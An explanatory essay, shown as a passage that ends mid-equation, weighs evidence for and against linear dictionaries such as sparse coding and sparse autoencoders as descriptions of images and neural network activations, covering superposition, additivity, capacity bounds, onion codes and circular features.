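# Are linear dictionaries an adequate approximation of images and neural network activations, given their known nonlinearities?

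## What a linear dictionary assumes and where the assumption is known to fail

A linear dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each data point. The weight on an atom for a given input is called a latent. In the 1990s, vision scientists used such dictionaries to model small patches of photographs and to explain the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. They later moved to hierarchical and nonlinear models. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, now fit dictionaries of the same form to activations, the vectors that a network's layers produce for a given input.

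Neither images nor neural network activations consist entirely of sums. Objects in a photograph hide one another, and some quantities inside networks lie along curves. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because "linear" can refer to several assumptions and "adequate" to several tests.

### Fitting the model

For a data point x, the model is

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero.

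The atoms aᵢ stay fixed once learned, while the latents zᵢ change from one data point to the next. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted this model to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes, so that x listed the (filtered) brightness of 256 pixels. Their method, sparse coding, minimises a cost with two terms. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

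E = ‖x − Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as activity spreads over more latents, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. Olshausen and Field tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) for the function S and got similar results with each. The procedure alternates between adjusting the latents for each patch, with the atoms fixed, until E stops falling, and shifting the atoms slightly to reduce the average remaining error over many patches. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the 192 atoms had settled, mostly into small oriented patterns like those that drive many V1 neurons, and the mean squared error was 10% of the image variance.

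In this scheme, the reconstruction is a linear function of the latents, but the latents are not a linear function of the input. Suppose there is a single atom of length 1, with S(z) = |z| and λ = 0.4. For an input of size x along the atom, the best latent is x − 0.2 if x exceeds 0.2, and zero if x lies between 0 and 0.2. An input of 0.1 gives a latent of 0, and an input of 0.5 gives 0.3. If the latent were linear in the input, the sum of these inputs, 0.6, would give 0.3, but it gives 0.4.

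When a dictionary has many atoms, the atoms also compete. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes a network in which each latent rises with the match between its atom and the image and falls with the activity of overlapping atoms, while a nonlinear self-inhibition term pushes it toward zero. The effect is strongest in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than the data has dimensions. The code then uses only the atoms that a given input needs, and the relation of input to output is no longer purely linear, as *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) notes. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) contrasts the implicit nonlinear transform of sparse coding with the explicit linear forward transform of independent component analysis, a closely related method.

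For network activations the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which replaces the search for latents with a formula. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. In the notation above, and following the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it computes

z = ReLU(Ux + b) and x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + c,

where x is now an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training learns the matrix U, the offsets b and c, and the atoms, again by minimising squared error together with a penalty or a cap on the number of active latents. The encoder is deliberately simple. Some SAE researchers argue that a code which only an iterative solver could read might be one that the network's own layers could not read either, though Shi and colleagues report that nobody had put this to an empirical test in the work they cite.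 The scale has changed more than the form has. One SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever become active.

A feature, meaning a variable that the network or the process behind the data actually uses, can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues expect almost all features to be nonlinear functions of the input, and claim linearity only for the step from features to activation vectors. An objection to a linear dictionary therefore has to be that the parts do not combine additively in the particular vector the dictionary describes, not just that the network contains nonlinear operations.

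### Superposition

An SAE normally has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Principal component analysis returns at most one direction per dimension, so it could not list all of these features.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂, so h is 1 when only the first is on and −1 when only the second is on. A decoder that reads the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second makes a mistake only when both are on and cancel to 0. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features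 are. Three features can share a plane in the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart. A decoder can read any one of them exactly when it is on alone, but if all three are on equally, they sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish this from all three being off.

So features can be stored linearly even when reading them accurately requires a nonlinear method. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg et al., 2026) separates the claim that features are represented linearly from the claim that later layers can access them linearly. To recover any combination of k active features out of d with one fixed linear map, the layer's width must grow roughly as k² log d, whereas solving a sparse optimisation problem for each input reduces this to about k log(d/k). Either way, the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, provided that few are active at once.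 In this theory, sparsity therefore allows a layer to store that many features, as well as making the output easier for people to read.

### A sum that fits and a sum that does not

Sounds add, as a linear dictionary assumes. If one instrument contributes 0.3 to the air pressure at a microphone and another contributes 0.8, the microphone records 1.1. But where an opaque object of brightness 0.3 covers one of brightness 0.8, the pixel is 0.3, not 1.1. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) draws this contrast between sound and image patches, and observes that research on sparse coding had examined the assumption of addition far less than, say, the choice of penalty.

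Their alternative gives each pixel the value of whichever active atom has the largest magnitude there. This is exactly right for two objects of equal brightness. In the example it gives 0.8, which is wrong because the rule doesn't account for which object is in front. Its error is 0.5, though, compared with 0.8 for the sum.

A linear dictionary can still reproduce the covered scene exactly. In a three-pixel version, the back object has brightness 0.8 and occupies the first two pixels, while the front object has brightness 0.3 and occupies the last two. The front object hides the back one in the middle pixel, so the image is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), but adding the whole objects gives (0.8, 1.1, 0.3). A dictionary could correct the middle pixel with a third atom, (0, 1, 0), at weight −0.8. It could also reproduce the image with two latents instead of three by replacing the back object's atom with one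 for its visible fragment, (1, 0, 0), at weight 0.8. The dictionary would then represent only a piece of the back object, and the outline of that piece depends on where the front object is.

A nonlinear network can turn image parts that do not add in pixel space into activations that roughly do. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) compares a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. Adding the first two pictures gives a blurry double exposure, but adding the activations they produce in an image-recognition network gives something close to the activation for the combined picture. Across ten further examples, the sum was a better match than a baseline in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in pixel space (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, and the match is only approximate.

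### Five assumptions

Shi and colleagues list five assumptions behind sparse dictionaries. Writers often group them all under the word "linear", although each can fail while the others hold.

*Additivity* is the assumption that features combine by addition along directions. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah gives two conditions for this. The vector for two features together must be the sum of their separate vectors, and a more intense feature must be the same vector scaled up. Occlusion breaks the addition condition in images. A network would break the scaling condition if it encoded different values of a variable only by the length of a vector.

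*One-dimensional atoms* means that each feature needs one direction and one number. *Sparsity* means that few latents are active for any data point. Activations may not be entirely sparse. Shi and colleagues review one proposal that treats them as a sparse sum plus a dense component that no small set of directions captures. A sparsity penalty would then leave some of the dense component in the residual, the part of the signal that the reconstruction omits, even after perfect training.

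*Layer-locality* is the assumption that one can analyze each layer separately. A dictionary fitted at one layer describes only that layer, so a feature that forms gradually over several layers may appear as unrelated atoms in different dictionaries.

*Uniqueness* is the assumption that the data and the objective single out one dictionary. Suppose a network represents a playing card by adding a vector for its suit to a vector for its rank. A dictionary of seventeen atoms, four for suits and thirteen for ranks, reconstructs every card exactly with two active latents. A dictionary with one atom for each of the fifty-two cards is also exact and needs only one active latent, so a sparsity penalty selects it if the dictionary can be that large. The network in this example uses suits and ranks, but a good fit to the data cannot by itself show this.

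Additivity and one-dimensionality are the pair most often confused, and a circle shows the difference. Let a network represent the time of the week by an angle θ, as

x = r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v + (other features),

where u and v are perpendicular directions and r is the strength of the feature. As θ runs through the week, the vector traces a circle in the plane of u and v. No single direction carries θ, so the feature is two-dimensional. Yet it adds to the other features like anything else, and doubling its strength doubles the vector. One-dimensionality fails and additivity survives.

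An SAE can reconstruct such a circle with four atoms, u, v, −u and −v, with at most two active at any point. It needs the negative pair because its latents cannot be negative. Alternatively, it might learn seven atoms spaced evenly around the circle, one for each day, so that a single latent reconstructs each day without error. For a point midway between two days, one active atom leaves an error of at least about 43% of the radius, and a second active atom removes it. Both arrangements describe the circle poorly, because they split what the network uses as one variable across several latents. Olah considers additivity the deeper property. He argues that multidimensional features would require only modest changes to existing methods, while a breakdown of additivity would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

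A circle found in a real network may not be a single two-dimensional feature. Olah suggests that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday on a circle of weekdays would favour a continuous variable over seven separate features that happen to form a ring. But in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto and colleagues find that ordered circles emerge even when a small network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. They also find that some features seem to encode a specific value, such as a coordinate or a cosine, along a single direction, which makes them one-dimensional but doesn't meet the conditions for additivity.

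### The weak and strong hypotheses

The additive picture of activations is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form is that networks represent many features as directions in activation space, and its strong form is that they represent all the features they use this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to a 2024 essay by Smith, but words the weak form more cautiously, as a claim about "some" features. The survey counted two new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

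A single feature that the network uses but does not store as a direction would refute the strong hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues think published counterexamples, including circles, already do. Under Olah's distinction, a circle contradicts "one direction per feature" but not additivity, so how much it counts against the hypothesis depends on the definition used. The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because a failure can always mean that someone chose the wrong feature. Each success, in turn, applies to only one model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

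That last possibility occurred in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the activation) were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but probes trained to separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. The board could be read linearly from the activations, but the researchers had first looked for each piece's color instead of whether it belonged to the current player.

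The weak hypothesis is enough for a dictionary to find something real. Treating a full list of atoms as a full account of a network's variables requires the strong hypothesis, and even that would not guarantee sparsity or uniqueness.

### Four standards of adequacy

An approximation is adequate for something, and people who fit dictionaries have had at least four aims in mind.

- *Reconstruction*: the weighted sum is close to the original signal. The usual score is variance explained, the share of the signal's variance that the reconstruction captures.
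- *Behaviour*: when the reconstruction replaces the signal, whatever comes next carries on as before. For a network, one substitutes x̂ for x at the chosen layer, runs the remaining layers and measures how much the predictions change.
- *Identification*: the atoms correspond to the features really used. Testing this takes either artificial data with known features or experiments that intervene on the network.
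- *Usefulness*: the dictionary helps with a practical task, such as detecting a concept or changing a model's output, and does so at least as well as the alternatives.

Shi and colleagues grade evidence on a finer scale of six levels, and warn that a result at one level does not establish the others. The three-pixel picture showed that a dictionary can reconstruct its data perfectly without identifying the true features, and the same problem occurs at scale. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though each dictionary had 3,200 atoms, enough for all 3,200 features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all of the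 features that generated them. The 7–9% figure is not a general recovery rate, because the fourth design reached 43%, and the features were independent random directions in 100 dimensions, without the correlation or hierarchy one would expect in a trained network.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without preserving the network's behaviour, because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the network relies on it. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. Perturbing that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the model's output. An SAE whose training also took the model's output into account used two latents for it.

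Preserving a model's behaviour does not guarantee that a dictionary has identified the model's features either. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learn different latents when trained from different random seeds, so even if they all preserve the output, they cannot all have found the one correct list of features.

Usefulness is the loosest standard, since a tool can work for reasons unrelated to its supposed meaning. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language-model activations with some of the SAEs' directions or activation patterns fixed at random values. On a test of editing facts by changing latents, these partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. However, other parts of the partly random SAEs still learned, and Shi and colleagues cite a more demanding test, of control over one specific behaviour, that does distinguish trained atoms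 from random ones. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee usefulness. In a comparison under scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or shifted data, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than plain logistic regression in every condition.

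## The case that linear dictionaries are good enough

Defenders of linear dictionaries accept that neural networks contain many nonlinear operations. They claim that these operations produce activations in which features add, so a weighted sum can describe the activations well even if it would describe the operations badly. Apart from practical successes, their case rests on a measurement of additivity, a theory of what training recovers, a calculation of how many features a layer can hold, and the way transformers (the type of network behind current language models) pass information between layers.

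### Measured additivity

The most direct argument is that activations add when researchers check. Klindt and colleagues start from Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a network represents a conjunction by superposition if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. If a continuous map added exactly for every pair, it would also meet the scaling condition, so the whole path from concepts to activations would be linear.

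In their test with an elephant and a pink ball, they generated the pictures with GPT-4 and took the activations from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They added the activations for the two separate pictures and compared the sum with the activation for the joint picture by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They repeated the test with photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. The baseline was the similarity between the two separate activations. The sum beat this baseline in activation space but not in pixel space. They also subtracted the activation for "ball" from that for "pink ball", added the activation for "elephant", and got a result close to "pink elephant". At least in this case, "pink" is roughly the same direction for a ball and an elephant.

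Besides having a small sample, the test covers only one network, and its baseline is lenient because adding two activations can raise their similarity to a third even if the third picture shows neither object. Suppose every activation consists of a component common to all images plus an unrelated component of the same length. Two such activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the sum of two has a similarity of about 0.58 with a third, because summing reinforces the common component. The pixel result is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but a comparison with unrelated pictures would have been a stronger control. The test also can't distinguish a sum from an average, because cosine similarity ignores length.

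A larger test would still face the binding problem, which Klindt and colleagues list as open. Adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A network that distinguishes these pictures must represent more than those four vectors. A dictionary can distinguish them by giving each combination its own atom, but ten colours and ten shapes then take 100 atoms instead of 20, and the atoms no longer show that the blue triangle and the blue square share a colour.

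### How two nonlinear maps can make a linear one

Identifiability theory, which studies when hidden causes can be recovered from data, gives a reason to expect additivity. Suppose a process g turns the causes of a picture, s, such as an object's size and position, into pixels, x = g(s), and the network turns those pixels into an activation, f(x). Both maps are nonlinear, but the combined map, f(g(s)), is linear if f undoes the nonlinearity of g. For example, if g cubes its input, and f takes the cube root and doubles it, the result is 2s.

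This requires g to be invertible, meaning that no two settings of the causes produce the same picture. Something in training must also favour the linear version, because a network that passed x along unchanged would keep all the information too, but its activation would be s³.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary classification can do this under the following assumptions. The causes form a vector s of length 1. Each class c has a central direction v_c, and the causes of its images cluster around that direction with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·s), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. There are enough classes, spread widely enough, to cover every dimension. The network is a continuous encoder followed by a linear classifier, and training has reached the global minimum of cross-entropy,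 the standard classification loss. Here is a simplified version of the reasoning for equally common classes.

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's class probabilities equal the true ones.
2. The true log-odds between classes a and b are κ(v_a − v_b)·s, which is linear in the causes. If κ is 10 and an image has v_a·s = 0.9 and v_b·s = 0.4, the log-odds are 5, or about 148 to 1 in favour of a.
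3. The network computes its own log-odds as (w_a − w_b)·f(x), where w_a and w_b are the classifier's weights for the two classes. This is linear in the activation.
4. The two expressions must agree for every image and every pair of classes. When the pairs cover all the dimensions, only one activation satisfies these equations for each image, and it is a linear function of s.

The training task matters because the second step eliminates any cause that doesn't affect the class probabilities, and training doesn't require the network to represent such a cause. But the labels don't have to be meaningful to people, since a companion theorem covers training in which every image has its own label.

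The experiments support the theorem most clearly in small cases. On artificial data with five causes and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the causes. This fell to 97.2% with ten causes and 82.1% with twenty. With five causes but much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), it fell to 65.5%, although the data still met the assumptions. On rendered images of simple shapes, the correlation between an object's true size and a linear prediction rose from 0.21 using pixels to 0.99 using the activations of a trained convolutional network. On camera images of real objects, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71. Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic variables such as orientation, because a network may map them to a curve, so these tests excluded some of the cases most likely to fail.

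If two networks recover the same causes up to a linear map, dictionaries fitted to them should also find similar latents. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained SAEs on the outputs of a range of vision and text models and measured how closely the models matched in which items they represented as similar. The match was typically closer for the sparse latents than for the activations they came from. This fits a shared linear structure, though it doesn't show that the networks use the latents. They model a representation as a sparse sum plus noise, which they connect to scarce training data because language models and text-embedding models matched more closely on common words than on rare ones. If they are right, a linear dictionary should describe rare inputs less well.

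The identifiability argument is weakest where its assumptions differ from those of a sparse dictionary. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the classification theorem assumes dense causes on a sphere and an activation with as many dimensions as there are causes. Superposition needs sparse causes and fewer dimensions than causes. The linearity also depends on the assumed shape of the clusters, because the log-odds in the second step are linear only for some shapes. With other shapes, the same steps could yield activations that are linear in a curved function of the causes. When Reizinger and colleagues drew their clusters from a Laplace distribution instead, the variance explained fell from 99.8% to 85.4%, but with a normal distribution it barely changed.

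A newer theorem sharpens the conflict with sparsity. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains a network to give similar activations to related views, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of activations Gaussian (bell-shaped). Suppose the causes behind the views are also Gaussian, and each has a correlation of ρ between the two views. Any function of the causes is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, and the part of degree n has a correlation of ρⁿ. With ρ = 0.9, a linear representation reaches 0.9, while one with a fifth of its variance in cubic parts reaches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.87. Training for agreement between views therefore removes curvature. The paper also proves the converse, that among worlds with independent causes and additive noise, this is guaranteed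 only when the causes are Gaussian. A sparse dictionary assumes causes that are usually zero and occasionally large, which are not Gaussian. In such a world, the most predictable function of a cause still increases with it, but along a curve.

### Storing features and reading them

Even if features add, a layer also needs enough room to give every concept its own direction. According to the capacity argument, superposition makes this possible in a layer with a few thousand dimensions, but the width required depends on how the next layer extracts the features.

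Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a feature linearly represented if it contributes its value times a fixed vector to the activation. They call it linearly accessible if the dot product of the activation with some fixed vector, the probe, returns that value. The two vectors can differ. Suppose a layer stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A text with both features, each with value 1, has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Using the "cat" vector as the probe gives 1.6 instead of 1, because "happy" adds 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the "happy" vector and gives exactly 1. This is one reason an SAE's encoder weights for a latent may legitimately differ from its atom.

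When features outnumber dimensions, no set of probes can remove all the interference. For the two features from the previous section that share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU decoder errs with probability p² if each feature is on with probability p. Dividing by each feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 when p is 10% and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder stays at 1/2 because the two features always contribute equally to the variance of h. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

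In larger layers, the required width grows with k, the number of features active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng assign each feature a random direction of length 1 and read the feature by taking a dot product with that direction. The error is the sum of the overlaps with the other active features. To keep it below ε for every possible combination, they require each overlap to be smaller than ε/k, in case all the errors have the same sign. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so the width m must grow roughly as k². For d features, any width above 4k² ln(d)/ε² is sufficient. They also prove that the growth must be nearly quadratic however the directions and probes are chosen.

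Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replies that a network doesn't need to succeed on every combination of active features. For one combination, chosen independently of the random directions, some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) keeps every feature's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k, as does the width for sparse optimisation.

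The table applies these formulas to a million features with a permitted error of 0.5, which is small enough to tell "on" from "off". The theory gives the growth for sparse optimisation only up to a constant, so the sparse optimisation row shows k ln(d/k), and only its trend can be compared with the other rows.

| Way of reading | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, every combination | 5,500 | 22,000 | 88,000 |
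| One linear map, 99% chance for a given combination | 760 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Sparse optimisation, every combination (up to a constant) | 61 | 115 | 216 |

A layer 4,096 dimensions wide could guarantee a linear readout of any four active features under the first formula, and could read out a given set of 26 with 99% probability under the second. Which figure better fits a trained network depends on whether its errors cancel. Vompa assumes that feature directions are independent and uniformly random, but features that often occur together in a real network may have related directions, and their errors may then add up. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

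Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that the worst-case width still grows nearly quadratically when each probe has an offset and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU decoder fails when both features are on and scores well only because that is rare. The result matters for SAEs because their encoders have this form. An encoder might misidentify the active atoms even when the activation is an exact sparse sum of atoms. Some of an SAE's error may therefore come from its encoder rather than its linear dictionary.

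Vompa's experiments give this some support. With 32 active latents, a standard SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations from CLIP, an image-and-text model. An SAE that picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next explained 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, both explained 99.9%, but replacing the activations with the standard SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, while using the step-by-step SAE's raised it by 0.041. Iteration alone isn't enough, though. A different iterative encoder helped on CLIP but made the loss on Qwen worse when it ran for more than a few steps.

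These capacity results show how much a layer could store if someone chose its directions well. They don't show that training finds such directions, or that the network can compute much with everything it stores. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of inputs. With fixed depth and numerical precision, the number of outputs such a network can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width, although the number it could store grows exponentially. Storage is therefore unlikely to limit such a network.

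### Linear connections between layers

The remaining argument is specific to transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later parts of the network read through matrices. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, use a matrix product called the OV circuit to determine what they copy. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Elhage and colleagues had already made the argument informally in *Toy Models of Superposition*, saying that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step only if the feature is represented linearly.

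Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to show that this preference is a necessity. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in more than one context and a linear readout can recover it. The feature "France", for example, is present in both "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Their theorem states that the part of the activation relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. To see why, suppose the readout takes the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 2, 0). The activations (3, 1, 5) and (1, 2, −4) both give 5. They differ by (2, −1, 9), which is perpendicular to w, so the difference doesn't affect the readout. The readout depends only on the activation's component along w.

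They infer that the activation for the word "France" should give the direction for France in other contexts. In the language model Llama 3 8B, they compared class names with sentences that describe a member of the class without naming it. Across four datasets, in 86% to 98% of attention heads, the name's activation was closer to the sentences for its own class than to those for other classes. Using the names as a classifier, with no training, they identified the correct animal class out of six 84% of the time and the correct emotion out of six 52% of the time. These scores are for the best single head, which makes the method look better than it is. In the much smaller GPT-2, the score for animals was 25%, against 17% for guessing.

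The theorem is circular as a proof that networks must use linear features, because its definition of a communicable feature already includes linear readability. It shows that a fixed linear map reads a feature the same way everywhere, which would be true of any w, even a random one. A feature can also be linearly readable without the network using it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of inputs from a suitable random one-layer network before any training.

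Saurez and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on readouts. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. So training doesn't always produce linearly readable features, and the kind of readout makes a difference, at least on this one small task.

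This result also limits the argument, because an ordinary transformer has nonlinear components that process its activations too. Most of its layers include a multilayer perceptron, which applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function, then another matrix, much like the output network in the experiment. If such a component lets a model store numbers in a form that no linear probe can decode, the same could happen in the middle of a language model. The pressure towards linear features should be strongest just before the unembedding matrix, where the next step is purely linear.

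Saurez and colleagues name two further limits. First, attention heads compute attention scores by multiplying one activation with another, and features used only for this may not be linear in the required sense. Second, the paper does not establish when an invariant subspace is a single direction. Saurez and colleagues estimate that a yes-or-no feature needs only one direction, but a feature with K possible values may need up to K − 1. The day of the week could therefore need six directions, while a standard dictionary gives each atom one.

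## The case that linear dictionaries misdescribe what networks compute

Critics of linear dictionaries argue that a dictionary can reconstruct activations closely and still misdescribe how the network works, because the network may use a variable that the dictionary splits up, blends with others or omits. For example, a dictionary could split the day of the week across six or seven atoms and still reconstruct it. The critics' evidence ranges from experiments on tiny networks to a philosophical argument about what it takes to know something. Different parts of it count against different assumptions, and much of it does not count against the assumption that features add together.

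### Storing order by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that encode a variable in the length of a vector (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store everything they retain in a single state vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of thirty and then repeat them, so when the reading stopped, the state vector had to hold every symbol and its position.

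A linear code would give each position its own set of directions. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared, and made its contribution smaller at each later position. Suppose there are two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and three positions with scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA then gives

1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

To decode this, one first subtracts the largest contribution, A at scale 1, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The largest part of the remainder is B at scale 0.1, and subtracting it leaves (0.01, 0), which is A at scale 0.01. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

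No fixed direction isolates the second symbol. Changing it from B to A moves the state by (0.1, −0.1), while the same change to the first symbol moves it by (1, −1), which is ten times as far in the same direction. A weighted sum that responds to the second symbol therefore responds ten times as strongly to the first. No single threshold on such a sum can identify the second symbol either. For example, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives a result near 1.1 or −0.9 when the second symbol is A, and near 0.9 or −1.1 when it is B.

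A dictionary with two atoms, A and B, would reconstruct all eight possible states exactly. Its latents for ABA would be 1.01 and 0.1, with the order of the symbols encoded in the decimal places. Anyone who read these latents as "A is strong and B is weak" would miss the order.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the sequence with the matching change. To test for one linear subspace per position, they learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. To test for an onion representation, they added the difference between two symbols' learned vectors to the state, scaled by an amount that depended on the position. In the example, changing the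 second symbol from B to A means adding 0.1·(A − B), which turns (1.01, 0.1) into (1.11, 0), the state for AAA.

| Dimensions in the state | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighbouring pair | One scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

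Every network got at least 95% of sequences exactly right. In the two smallest, only the scale-based edit worked. The search for subspaces succeeded on a small control network that copied sequences without receiving its own outputs as input, so its failure on the two smallest was not simply because it was too weak for small networks. The largest networks did have a linear code.

This result violates only the scaling half of additivity. The contributions still add up, but A at scale 0.01 represents A in a different position rather than a weaker A.

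Defenders can reply that the networks learned onion codes because they had too few dimensions for linear ones. Nine positions and thirty symbols make 270 combinations, of which nine are active at once. With the permitted error of 0.5 and 99% reliability used in the earlier table, Vompa's formula gives about 780 dimensions as sufficient for a linear readout. The match with the table is rough, but the networks with 512 and 1,024 dimensions learned linear codes, and those with 48 and 64 were far too narrow. The networks were also recurrent and trained on a toy task. Csordás and colleagues chose them partly because of interest in a newer family of recurrent models, structured state-space models, and did not look for onions in a transformer.

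Lack of room doesn't fully excuse the linear methods, since people usually fit a dictionary because a network has too few dimensions for its features. The scale-based edit also worked at least 94% of the time on the largest networks, so a successful linear test doesn't rule out a magnitude-based mechanism. Nothing in the linear results suggested the onion mechanism. Csordás and colleagues thought of it after inspecting the small networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state, and seeing them close gradually as the sequence went on.

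### Circles and modular arithmetic

Researchers have found circular features in full-sized language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, a location is just two features. A circle cannot be separated in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, because when one is 0 the other must be at one of its extremes, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero at most points.

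To find such features, they grouped the atoms of SAEs by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. In the larger Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. The dictionaries split each circle across several atoms, which had to be grouped to recover it.

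A circle in a plot may be incidental, since Prieto and colleagues' small networks produced ordered circles from features that were each one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore chose calculations that would need the circle, such as finding the day two days after Saturday. They altered the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the effects on the answers indicated that the circle was the basic unit of computation in these tasks. They also found that the circle of days in Mistral 7B represents time as continuous, which is close to the property that Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test is meant to detect.

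A circle suits this arithmetic because addition becomes rotation. If Monday is at 0° and each day adds 360/7, or about 51.4°, Saturday is at 257.1°. Two more days add 102.9°, which brings the total to 360°, and that is Monday again. In coordinates, the horizontal part of the new position is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

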